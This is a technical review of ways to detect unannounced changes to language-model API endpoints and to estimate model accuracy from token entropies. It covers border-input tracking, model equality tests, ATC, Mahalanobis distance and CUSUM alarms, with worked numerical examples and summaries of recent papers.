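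The customer then picks five border inputs and collects 50 reference replies for each. A later check takes three new replies per prompt and measures the total variation distance between their distribution and the reference, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a prompt split evenly between two answers, three identical replies give a distance of 0.5, and two of one and one of the other give 0.17. The average over five such prompts is about 0.25 if the model hasn't changed, and 0.5 if it now always gives the same answer to each prompt. An unchanged model would still give three identical answers on all five prompts about once in 1,000 checks, or nine times a year with hourly checks, so a single high reading is weak evidence of a change.

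On an extended version of the benchmark with nine open models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method had an AUROC of 0.61 at a similar cost, and reaching 0.88 with that method cost $67 a year. B3IT also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. Log-probability tracking is still cheaper and slightly more accurate where an API supports it.

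Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. This rule filters out chance readings, but it also excludes any change that lasted less than four days or came close to the start or end of the trial.

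Eight endpoints met the condition. Good outside evidence supports one of these detections. On 29 January, according to its public changelog, the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Two more alarms, on other providers' copies of a DeepSeek model, came around the time Together AI replaced the same model. This timing is suggestive at best, since the other providers may have acted for unrelated reasons.

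The prompts work only for the model on which the customer found them. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the customer has to search for new ones after a real change.

### Tests on longer texts

Model equality testing, the weakest method in the benchmark above, was built for a somewhat different purpose. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses it to check whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises. For an open-weight model, the customer can run the published weights, or have someone else run them, and compare the output with the endpoint's. This can reveal that a provider has used a compressed version from the first day, which a tracker that compares an endpoint only with its own past can't detect.

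The test counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Let $k(y,y')$ be that count, $y$ and $y'$ texts from the reference, and $z$ and $z'$ texts from the endpoint, all in reply to the same prompt. The distance between the two sources is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

If two texts from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but texts from different sources agree at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the sources are identical, the distance is zero.

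Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and sampled ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the output) with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone. Many of the altered models in the later benchmark had changed far less, so the low AUROC there is consistent with these results.

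In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

A customer can also measure text properties that people can interpret. In the preprint *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked five older OpenAI models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features such as word count, sentiment and vocabulary, and compared the models on each feature separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Word count, one of the simplest features, was among the best at distinguishing the models.

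One paper measured sensitivity by comparing collections that mixed texts from two models in slightly different proportions. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count detected a difference of 3 percentage points in 97% of comparisons, but never detected a difference of 2 points. Sentiment was second-best, though the paper reports its detection rate for a 4-point difference as 84% in the text and 64% in a table.

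These figures probably overstate how well a real monitor would perform. Two independent collections of 22,000 texts typically differ by about 0.008 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by chance. For a 1-point difference in the mixture, Dima and colleagues report a gap of only 0.003 on another feature, perplexity (how surprising a text is to a reference model). Their two collections probably shared most of their texts, which would remove the sampling noise a customer would face when comparing this month's texts with last month's. The sudden fall from 97% to zero also fits this explanation, because the success rate would decline gradually with independent samples.

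Even with better sampling, the method needs thousands of texts, while B3IT uses 15 one-token replies per check. But the method also gives the customer some information about what has changed. In another test, Dima and colleagues told a Llama model that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and also told it to ignore that statement. Average sentiment over 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, a shift too small to see in a single review. Calling the model the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test detected both instructions, but the drop in sentiment would not have shown that the second one was cheerful.

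### Finding the cause of an alarm

The cause of a detected change is rarely confirmed, but Stability Monitor found one of the few exceptions. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts every few hours and combines the evidence from successive checks. In December 2025 it raised an alarm for the provider Parasail, although the advertised model had stayed the same. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

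Stability Monitor found that output from one provider's copy of the Kimi K2 model differed from that copy's earlier output at nearly every check in November 2025, while output from the copy hosted by Moonshot, the model's developer, never did. Such frequent changes make it hard to define an endpoint's normal behavior. In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected a new model, a compressed model or new serving software at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

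Different settings can trigger an alarm even when the weights and hardware stay the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperature, sampling limits, system prompts and serving software, often without documenting them. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, measured how much this matters for current commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In their test, an endpoint picks from short lists of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, and its answers are compared with a stored reference. With 250 answers, the test was right in more than 99.5% of audits for each of four advertised models, counting both honest endpoints and those serving a different model.

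Miao and colleagues then kept the model and changed only its settings. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in JSON, a structured data format, the test rejected it as different in 99% to 100% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. They tested complete replacements and changed settings, so their results don't show whether the test would detect a small update to a frontier model.

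An alarm also doesn't show whether the model has got worse. The prompt "x" has no correct answer, and $S$ uses absolute differences, so replacing a good model with a bad one gives the same value as the reverse. These methods can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no effect that users would notice. This sensitivity helps a researcher who needs to reproduce an experiment, but a company that investigated every detectable change would spend much of its time on harmless ones.

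Quality can also drop without triggering an alarm. The answers to the test prompt "x" would stay the same if a provider sent only long prompts to a cheaper model, or if a product built around the model had a bug, like those in Claude Code. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompt and send it to the original model.

Nor can a fixed prompt detect a change in what users ask, so a company still has to monitor its own traffic for that.

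Benchmarks with known answers measure quality more directly, but running them continuously is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their tracker to decide when a more thorough investigation is worthwhile. At the rate of change they observed, each endpoint would need one about once a year, plus any triggered by false alarms.

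## Estimating accuracy from the entropy of responses

An operator can label one set of replies and use it to estimate accuracy on later traffic, instead of running benchmarks continuously. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested whether token probabilities alone are enough for this. Their method estimates the share of correct replies in a slice of traffic, such as one customer's requests or all questions on one topic. This share is what operators most want to know, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm can't provide it because it shows only that something has changed.

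### Seventeen numbers for each reply

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compute the entropy at each position from only the 20 most likely tokens, because many APIs return no more than that. Leaving out the rest made little difference in a test on one model, Phi-3.5-mini. Using the whole vocabulary changed the AUROC of almost every statistic by less than 0.01. The two exceptions changed by up to 0.03 and did slightly better with only 20 tokens.

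A 300-token reply gives 300 entropies, but the method summarizes a reply of any length in 17 numbers. Ten describe the distribution of the entropies: their mean, standard deviation, maximum, five percentiles, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). Another is the sum of the entropies. The last six are computed from the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens and include the average log-probability and the lowest token probability.

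Only 14 of the 17 numbers are distinct, because the other three are copies on a different scale. For example, perplexity is $e^{-\bar\ell}$ and the geometric mean of the token probabilities is $e^{\bar\ell}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean log-probability.

A classifier then learns from labelled replies to turn the summary into a probability $\hat P(x)$ that reply $x$ is correct. The estimated accuracy of a slice $D$ is the average of these probabilities:

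$$\hat A(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\hat P(x).$$

Averaging the replies' estimated probabilities of being correct works better than counting the replies that are probably correct. If every reply in a slice has a 60% chance of being right, counting those above 50% gives an accuracy of 100%, while averaging gives the correct 60%. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) reviews the theory behind this. Averages of well-calibrated probabilities are accurate under covariate shift. The estimate therefore stays accurate when new traffic contains more high-entropy replies, as long as replies with the same entropy summary are right as often as before.

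### A threshold on a single score

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the main alternative, requires only one score per reply. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) developed it for ordinary classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If 70% of an operator's labelled replies are correct, the operator sets a threshold that 70% of those replies score above. If 55% of the replies in a new slice score above the same threshold, the estimated accuracy of that slice is 55%.

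In symbols, let $s_i$ be the scores of $n$ labelled replies with accuracy $A_0$, and $s'_j$ the scores of $m$ new ones. The operator chooses $t$ so that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[s_i>t]=A_0,\qquad\text{and estimates}\qquad \hat A=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[s'_j>t].$$

The score can be the maximum probability or the negative of the entropy. Its scale doesn't matter, so it need not be calibrated.

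The replies above the threshold are not all correct. Out of 1,000 labelled replies, the 700 above it might include 70 wrong ones, and the 300 below it would then include 70 right ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel. On new data, the estimate is accurate as long as they still do:

$$A-\hat A=P(\text{right, below }t)-P(\text{wrong, above }t).$$

Suppose 550 of 1,000 new replies are above the threshold, but 120 of those are wrong and 40 of the replies below it are right. Then 470 replies are right, so accuracy is 47% and the estimate of 55% is eight percentage points too high. Confident errors therefore inflate ATC's estimate, just as they inflate the mean confidence shown on a dashboard.

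Garg and colleagues tested ATC mostly on image classifiers. With the entropy score, its average error was 0.8 percentage points on new photographs collected to resemble ImageNet and on artistic versions of ImageNet's objects, compared with 6.0 for averaging the classifier's confidence. On Civil Comments, the collection used in the toxicity experiment above, the error was about 7 points for ATC and 11 for averaging confidence. ATC did much worse when the test images showed kinds of object that were missing from training, with errors of up to 18 points. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift.

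### Nine models and ten benchmarks

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine open models with about 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. The easiest included GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the hardest included OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. A separate model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each final answer with the known correct answer. In the revised paper, people checked 1,000 of its decisions and agreed with 99% of them.

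They trained the classifier on every possible group of one, two, three or four benchmarks,

$$\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{2}+\binom{10}{3}+\binom{10}{4}=385$$

groups in all, and estimated accuracy on the benchmarks left out. Combined with three types of classifier and other settings, this produced more than 160,000 configurations. But all of them estimate the same 90 accuracies, one for each model on each benchmark, so the evidence is less extensive than that figure suggests.

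The January version, which uses a summary of only 11 numbers, gives results for each model. One classifier was trained on an easy and a hard benchmark (GSM8K and OlympiadBench), and another on two benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. The errors in the table are differences between estimated and true accuracy, averaged over the eight remaining benchmarks, so an error of 0.09 means nine percentage points. The rank correlation is 1 if the estimates put the benchmarks in the right order.

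| Model | Error, easy and hard training | Error, intermediate training | Rank correlation, classifier (easy and hard) | Rank correlation, entropy sum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
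| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The classifier usually put the benchmarks in nearly the right order, but the sum of the entropies, which needs no labels or training, did about as well. It ranked the benchmarks better than the classifier for four models, equally well for two and worse for three. Most of the differences are tiny, since with eight benchmarks, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect order lowers the correlation by 0.02. Ordering the benchmarks also isn't a very demanding test, because school arithmetic and olympiad problems differ so much in difficulty.

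The entropy sum can't estimate accuracy by itself, so the revised version compares the classifier with ATC, which turns a single score into an estimate. Over all training groups, the best version of ATC had a median error of 0.08. The 17-number classifier had a median error of 0.11, and a version with only the ten distribution statistics had 0.13. With a good choice of training data, one that combined easy and hard tasks, the entropy classifier matched ATC at 0.09. The comparison slightly favors ATC because it uses the best-performing score, and an operator would have to choose a score before knowing which one works best.

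ATC probably did well in part because it can extrapolate. LiveMathBench, another of the ten, was so hard that the nine models solved only 11% of it on average. Suppose that even the lowest-entropy replies to it were right only 40% of the time. A random forest, one of the classifiers in the experiment, averages over examples it has seen, so if it were fitted to these replies, it would never estimate more than 40% for any slice, however easy. ATC would set a threshold that only 11% of the LiveMathBench replies exceed. Perhaps 90% of replies on school arithmetic would exceed it, and ATC would then estimate 90% accuracy there.

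Other work does find a benefit from combining scores. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) trains classifiers on labelled replies and finds that they consistently improve on the original uncertainty scores, though the best type of classifier depends on the task. Part of that gain may come from the labels, which ATC also uses.

### Entropy sums and response length

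Memoli Buffa and Del Corro justify summarizing the entropies with several statistics by showing that no single statistic was best in every case at separating right from wrong replies. For example, the best statistic for Phi-3.5-mini was the 10th percentile of the entropies on the MATH benchmark and their sum on GSM8K.

But in their results, the entropy sum was nearly always a good choice. They give AUROCs for all nine models on three benchmarks, or 27 cases. The entropy sum had the highest AUROC of the 17 numbers in 17 of the 27 cases and was never more than 0.05 behind the best. Its AUROC was usually between 0.74 and 0.93. The exception was Qwen3 8B on MATH, where it fell to 0.60 and no other number passed 0.65.

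The summed entropy equals the mean entropy multiplied by the number of tokens, so it also measures the reply's length. Length seems to account for much of the sum's success. On MATH, the mean entropy of Gemma 3 12B's replies had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the sum reached 0.89. For GPT-OSS, the average negative log-probability had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing, while the sum of the same values had 0.91. Models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also cut replies off at 2,048 tokens, so a reply that hits this limit may end before giving an answer.

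Response length is a useful signal on benchmarks but unreliable in production, because operators often change it on purpose. When Anthropic's word limits made Claude Code worse, a monitor based on the entropy sum would probably have shown an improvement, since shorter replies have smaller sums. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that asking for shorter solutions can shift the entropies without changing the model's ability.

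### Good averages from poor rankings

An estimator can get the accuracy of a slice right even if it can't identify which replies are wrong. Suppose a model answers 90% of arithmetic questions and 30% of olympiad questions correctly, and a classifier gives every arithmetic reply a 0.9 probability of being correct and every olympiad reply 0.3. Both slice estimates are exactly right, but the AUROC within each slice is 0.5 because all the scores are equal.

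Errors on single replies matter to the slice estimate only if they don't cancel. Let $z_x$ be 1 if reply $x$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\hat A(D)-A(D)=\frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\bigl(\hat P(x)-z_x\bigr).$$

A probability of 0.6 for a right reply contributes −0.4, and a probability of 0.4 for a wrong one contributes +0.4. If the positive and negative terms sum to zero, the estimate is correct.

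Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared the error in estimated accuracy on each held-out benchmark with the AUROC for its individual replies. AUROC explained 0.5% of the variation in this error with easy and hard training data, and 9.7% with intermediate data. The error could be low even when the ranking of individual replies was close to guessing.

More traffic wouldn't make the estimates much better. In a slice of 500 replies, chance typically moves the share of right answers by about two percentage points, so most of a nine-point error must be a consistent bias, which remains however many replies the operator adds. That bias might do little harm if the operator only compares the same slice from one week to the next, because it would affect both weeks equally. But the benchmark experiments don't test this, because they compare different tasks instead of following one slice over time.

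Mixed data can also make a response-level score look better than it is. In the example with arithmetic and olympiad questions, pooling equal numbers from both slices gives an AUROC of 0.81, because most right answers come from arithmetic and most wrong ones from the olympiad. The score can only separate the two kinds of question, but an operator might conclude that it identifies wrong answers.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports the opposite combination, scores that rank answers well but whose levels are unreliable. It trains a small network on a model's hidden states to decide which answers need no human review. The network's AUROC was 0.82 on datasets it had not seen in training, compared with 0.88 on familiar ones. But the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, and the same threshold let through a larger share of wrong answers.

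The fall in accuracy alone can cause this. Suppose 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones exceed the threshold on both kinds of data. Of the answers that pass, 96% are right when overall accuracy is 81%, but only 92% are right when it is 65%. To keep 95% of the automated answers correct on the new datasets, the operator would have to set a stricter threshold, and only 20.7% of answers would pass. Finding that threshold requires labels from the new data.

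### The labelled examples

In the revised version, the error varied more than twofold depending on the training benchmarks. Training on GSM8K and OlympiadBench gave a median error of 0.087 across all models and settings. The best group of four benchmarks was hardly better, at 0.086, while the worst group of four gave 0.191 and the worst pair 0.259. All the worst groups contained only difficult benchmarks, so the classifier was trained on few examples of success.

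An operator should therefore label examples of both success and failure, not just the most recent complaints or the easiest cases to check. This is hard for a new product because the operator doesn't yet know which requests will be difficult for the model. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had named GSM8K and OlympiadBench as a plausible pair before looking for the best combination, so that result is not purely hindsight. But all ten benchmarks have checkable answers, and none involves writing code or summarising a document.

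The method depends on how the model writes its reply, not on what the question is about, which may help it with new topics. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, compared signals from the question and from the reply on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier trained on the text of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, had an average AUROC of 0.66 on that test but only 0.55 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The mean log-probability of the replies, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.68 on MMLU-Pro and 0.78 on TriviaQA.

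Nguyen also found that combining signals carelessly can be worse than using the best one alone. For Qwen2.5 7B, the mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.71, but a plain average of all Nguyen's signals had only 0.52, because the weak signals diluted the good one. A trained classifier can avoid this by giving weak signals less weight, but those weights may not suit new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that combines token probabilities with agreement between repeated answers. The method was well calibrated on familiar data but in some cases did worse on new tasks than the raw token probabilities, which suggests that the relation between the two signals varies between datasets.

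The simplest alternative is to label a few replies from each slice. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (2024) uses the accuracy of a small labelled sample as a baseline, and the same comparison is sobering here. If a model's true accuracy on a slice is 50%, the share of right answers in a random sample of $n$ replies is off on average by about

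$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

Estimating accuracy from 20 labelled replies gives a typical error of 0.09, the same as the entropy estimate with well-chosen training data. Labelling 20 replies is practical for one slice, but weekly estimates for 200 slices would need 4,000 labels a week. At that scale, estimates from existing logs start to be worthwhile. They can at least suggest where to focus labelling, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend using them mainly for this purpose.

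### Open-ended chat

In the revised version, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tested the method on chat. Most chat requests don't have one right answer, as mathematics problems do, so they used a single judge's scores in place of known answers. The estimates tracked those scores across categories for only four of the nine models, with a correlation of up to 0.91.

The test covered 11 categories of request, so even the best result is imprecise. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.91 over 11 points runs from about 0.68 to 0.98 by the usual approximation, and any correlation below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also centred the predictions, which removes their overall level. The correlations therefore measure whether the method can tell stronger categories from weaker ones, not whether it could detect a drop that affected every category equally, as might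 happen after a bad model update.

Higher entropy goes with wrong answers in mathematics, but the relationship may reverse in chat. According to a table of correlations for the individual numbers, chat categories with a higher mean entropy received higher scores from the judge for eight of the nine models. The correlation was 0.94 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.43 for GPT-OSS, the only exception. A reversal is plausible because a request for a poem has many good continuations, so the model spreads its probability widely even when it writes well, while a factual question has few. But the signs for two of the other measures don't fit this pattern, so the table may contain an error.

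If the reversal is real, a classifier trained on mathematics to treat high entropy as a sign of failure would tend to rank chat categories backwards. An operator serving both mathematics and chat would need separate labelled examples for each. A change in the mix of traffic could also distort a single overall estimate. If more users asked for poems, average entropy would rise and estimated accuracy would fall, even if the replies were as good as before.

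Relying on one judge adds that judge's errors to the results. When Nguyen had two Claude models judge the same 100 answers, they disagreed on 13, even though the answers came from tests with known solutions. If the chat judge preferred longer replies, the entropy sum would correlate with its scores simply because both rise with length. Agreement with a second judge, or with people, would be stronger evidence that the estimates reflect quality.

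### Changes to the model and its settings

Entropies depend on the model and how the operator runs it, as well as on the question. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran the same 500 MATH problems on Phi-3.5-mini at four temperatures between 0.3 and 1.0. The best-performing statistics, including the entropy sum and the 10th percentile, ranked replies well at every temperature, with an AUROC of about 0.77 to 0.84. A classifier or threshold fitted at one temperature might still misestimate accuracy at another, because a uniform rise in entropy leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes more replies past a fixed threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser found a similar problem in conformal prediction.

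Changing the model would be a bigger problem. On MATH, the maximum entropy separated right from wrong replies with an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3 4B but only 0.54 for the larger Qwen3 8B. If a provider replaced the first with the second, the old classifier would still produce plausible accuracy estimates, even though the maximum entropy would barely distinguish right from wrong replies. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro therefore advise operators to validate the method on the model they serve.

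An operator would have to label new replies and refit the classifier or threshold after each change of model, and probably after changes to the temperature, length limit or system prompt. Customers whose API returns log-probabilities could also track these on a fixed prompt to detect changes the provider doesn't announce. An alarm would be a reason to distrust the accuracy estimates until someone had checked them against fresh labels.

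## Combining several signals in one alarm

The 17 numbers in the entropy summary all come from the same token probabilities. An operator can also record signals from other sources, such as the length of a reply, the time it took or the results of tool calls, and use a multivariate monitor to judge them together. This can reveal changes that don't show up in any single signal. But every extra signal adds noise, as Nguyen found with a plain average of signals.

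### Ordinary readings in an unusual combination

Suppose an operator tracks the length of each reply and the sum of its entropies. The operator standardises both signals by subtracting the usual mean and dividing by the usual standard deviation. Longer replies tend to have larger sums, so let the correlation be 0.8.

A reply then arrives with a reading of (1.5, −1.5), which means it is fairly long but has a fairly low entropy sum. About 13% of values on a bell curve lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so neither value is unusual on its own. But longer replies normally have higher entropy sums, so the combination is unusual.

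The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is. For a reading $x$, with usual means $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how the signals vary together, its square is

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

For two standardised signals with correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$D^2=\frac{x_1^2-2\rho x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The reading (1.5, −1.5) gives $D^2 = 8.1/0.36 = 22.5$, while (1.5, 1.5) gives 2.5. If the signals jointly follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ exceeds 5.99 for 5% of ordinary readings and 22.5 for about one in 77,000.

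A joint limit can also prevent alarms that separate limits would raise. The reading (2.1, 2.1) exceeds the usual 5% limit of 1.96 on both signals, but its $D^2$ is 4.9, below the joint limit of 5.99.

Factories use the same calculation for products with several measurements. The textbook chapter *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts* works through 20 groups of measurements of two correlated quantities. A chart that combines both quantities flags two groups that look normal when each quantity is charted separately.

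### The cost of extra signals

The simplest way to combine signals is to give each its own alarm and respond if any of them fires. With ten independent alarms, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, use such a rule for models that make predictions from tables of data. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, a detector that examined one variable at a time missed a small change in the recorded ages that increased the model's false positives. Zafar and colleagues therefore run four checks and call for an audit if any of them gives a warning. If the checks were independent and each had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate would be about 19%.

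An operator can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by making each alarm stricter or by combining all the signals into one $D^2$. Both choices make some changes harder to detect. The table gives the chance of an alarm for 20 independent signals, with changes measured in standard deviations of the signals.

| Monitor | One signal shifts by 3 | All 20 signals shift by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One affected signal alone | 85% | 17% |
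| 20 separate alarms with stricter limits | 52% | 36% |
| One alarm on the pooled $D^2$ | 36% | 78% |

When only one signal changes, the other 19 add random variation to $D^2$ and raise its 5% limit from 3.84 to 31.4. A shift that the affected signal alone would reveal 85% of the time then goes undetected more than half the time. When all the signals change slightly, pooling them works much better than separate alarms. The operator therefore needs some idea of how a failure will affect the signals before choosing how to combine them.

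These figures also assume the operator knows the normal means and covariances exactly. With 20 signals, the operator has to estimate 20 means, 20 variances and 190 covariances from healthy data. By the textbook's formula, the 5% limit for a new reading rises from 31.4 to about 64 if the operator has only 50 healthy readings, and to about 33 with 500.

A joint test can also be suited to a different kind of change from the one that occurs. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) compared several tests on simulated data with 2 to 2,500 dimensions. Hotelling's $T^2$, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to means, was among the best when the means differed. When only the spread differed, the best was a new test that counts how often an old reading's nearest neighbour is also an old reading.

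An older version of that test, which also counts new readings with new neighbours, lost almost all its power, probably because widely scattered new readings lie closer to the old cluster than to each other. Old readings then have old neighbours more often, new readings have new neighbours less often, and the total hardly changes.

### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

Each reading so far has had to look unusual by itself. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), the method that detected small, persistent changes in Leong's simulation, removes that requirement. For a standardised signal $y_t$, it keeps the total

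$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+y_t-k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the smallest shift that the operator wants to detect quickly. Ordinary readings average zero, so subtracting $k$ keeps pulling the total down. A second total detects shifts in the other direction.

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, gives an example with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$. After seven ordinary readings, the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. The next five standardised readings are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43. None exceeds a limit of three standard deviations, but the total climbs from 0.1 to 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 5.0 and 5.9. The fourth of these totals is just under 5 before rounding, so the alarm comes at the fifth.

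On average, a three-standard-deviation limit takes 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while CUSUM takes 10. CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, one every 465 readings instead of every 370. For a shift of three standard deviations, CUSUM is slightly slower, taking 2.6 readings instead of 2.0.

The disadvantage is that errors in the baseline also accumulate. If the operator's estimate of the normal mean is off by half a standard deviation, the error has the same effect as a permanent shift. According to the chapter's table, the average time to an alarm then falls from 465 readings to 38, even though nothing has changed.

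### Six detectors on the same streams

In the October 2026 preprint *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues tested CUSUM and other detectors on decision models, which are language models that choose from a numbered list of options and give a probability for each. Such a model might, for example, send a customer's message to the right department. The stream experiments used fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

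SHIFT-JEV records four kinds of signal for each decision, including uncertainty, format and consistency. The uncertainty signals are the entropy, the highest probability, the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. The format signal is the share of probability that the model gives to valid option numbers. A low share means the model is likely to write something else. To measure consistency, the system rotates the order of the options and checks whether the model still prefers the same one. This doubles the computation, so Saeed and colleagues used it only on the smaller model.

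The fourth signal is a hidden-state distance. The system averages the final layer's hidden states over the input text and measures how far this average is from its ten nearest neighbours among 400 reference inputs. The list of options does not affect the average.

A logistic regression combines the first three kinds of signal into a risk score, the estimated probability that the decision is wrong. CUSUM monitors this score and some of the individual signals, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares recent risk scores with a reference set.

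The last detector examines only the decisions. It counts how often the model chose each label in a window of 50 items, and compares these counts $O_j$ with the expected counts $E_j$:

$$\chi^2=\sum_j\frac{(O_j-E_j)^2}{E_j}.$$

Suppose a model sorts news into four topics that are normally equally common, so the expected count for each topic in a window of 50 stories is 12.5. If the latest window contains 30, 10, 6 and 4 stories on the four topics, $\chi^2$ is 34.2, far above the ordinary 5% limit of 7.8. SHIFT-JEV sets its own limit by simulation, as Leong's monitor did.

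Each simulated stream had 200 normal items followed by 200 from a changed source. Domain shift introduced new tasks, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. In the emerging-classes streams, half the requests did not fit any of the specific options. Class-prior shift (label shift) made some news topics far more common than others. Candidate perturbations changed the options, for instance by rewording them or adding a near-duplicate. The table gives the percentage of streams in which each detector raised an alarm, with the smaller model first.

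| Detector | Domain | Emerging classes | Class prior | Changed options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, highest probability | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
| CUSUM, entropy | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| CUSUM, hidden-state distance | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| CUSUM, risk score | 99 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 36 / 20 | 7 / 3 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, risk score | 97 / 99 | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 33 | 3 / 7 |
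| Label histogram | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

Only the label histogram detected class-prior shift, after about 36 items on average. A sports story is as easy to classify when sports stories are common as when they are rare, so neither the model's confidence nor its hidden states look unusual. The histogram needs only the model's choices, which a customer can collect through any API. But it requires a fixed set of labels, which open-ended chat lacks.

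The class-prior shift may have been easier to detect because its data covered only news, while the normal data covered news and three other tasks. If the first half of each stream mixed all four tasks, the histogram test may have detected the disappearance of the other three, not just the new balance of topics.

The number of answer options may also have made domain shift and emerging classes easier to detect. The normal tasks have only a few options per question, while the emerging-classes task has 16 and two of the three new domains have 20 and 77. More options tend to lower the highest probability, and the risk score directly includes the number of options, which an operator already knows without a monitor.

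This could explain why CUSUM on entropy did so badly. Saeed and colleagues normalise entropy by dividing it by its maximum for the number of options. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.7 among 4 options, and later 0.6 among 16, with the remainder spread evenly in each case. The lower top probability suggests that the model has become less certain, but normalised entropy also falls, from 0.68 to 0.63, which suggests that it has become more certain.

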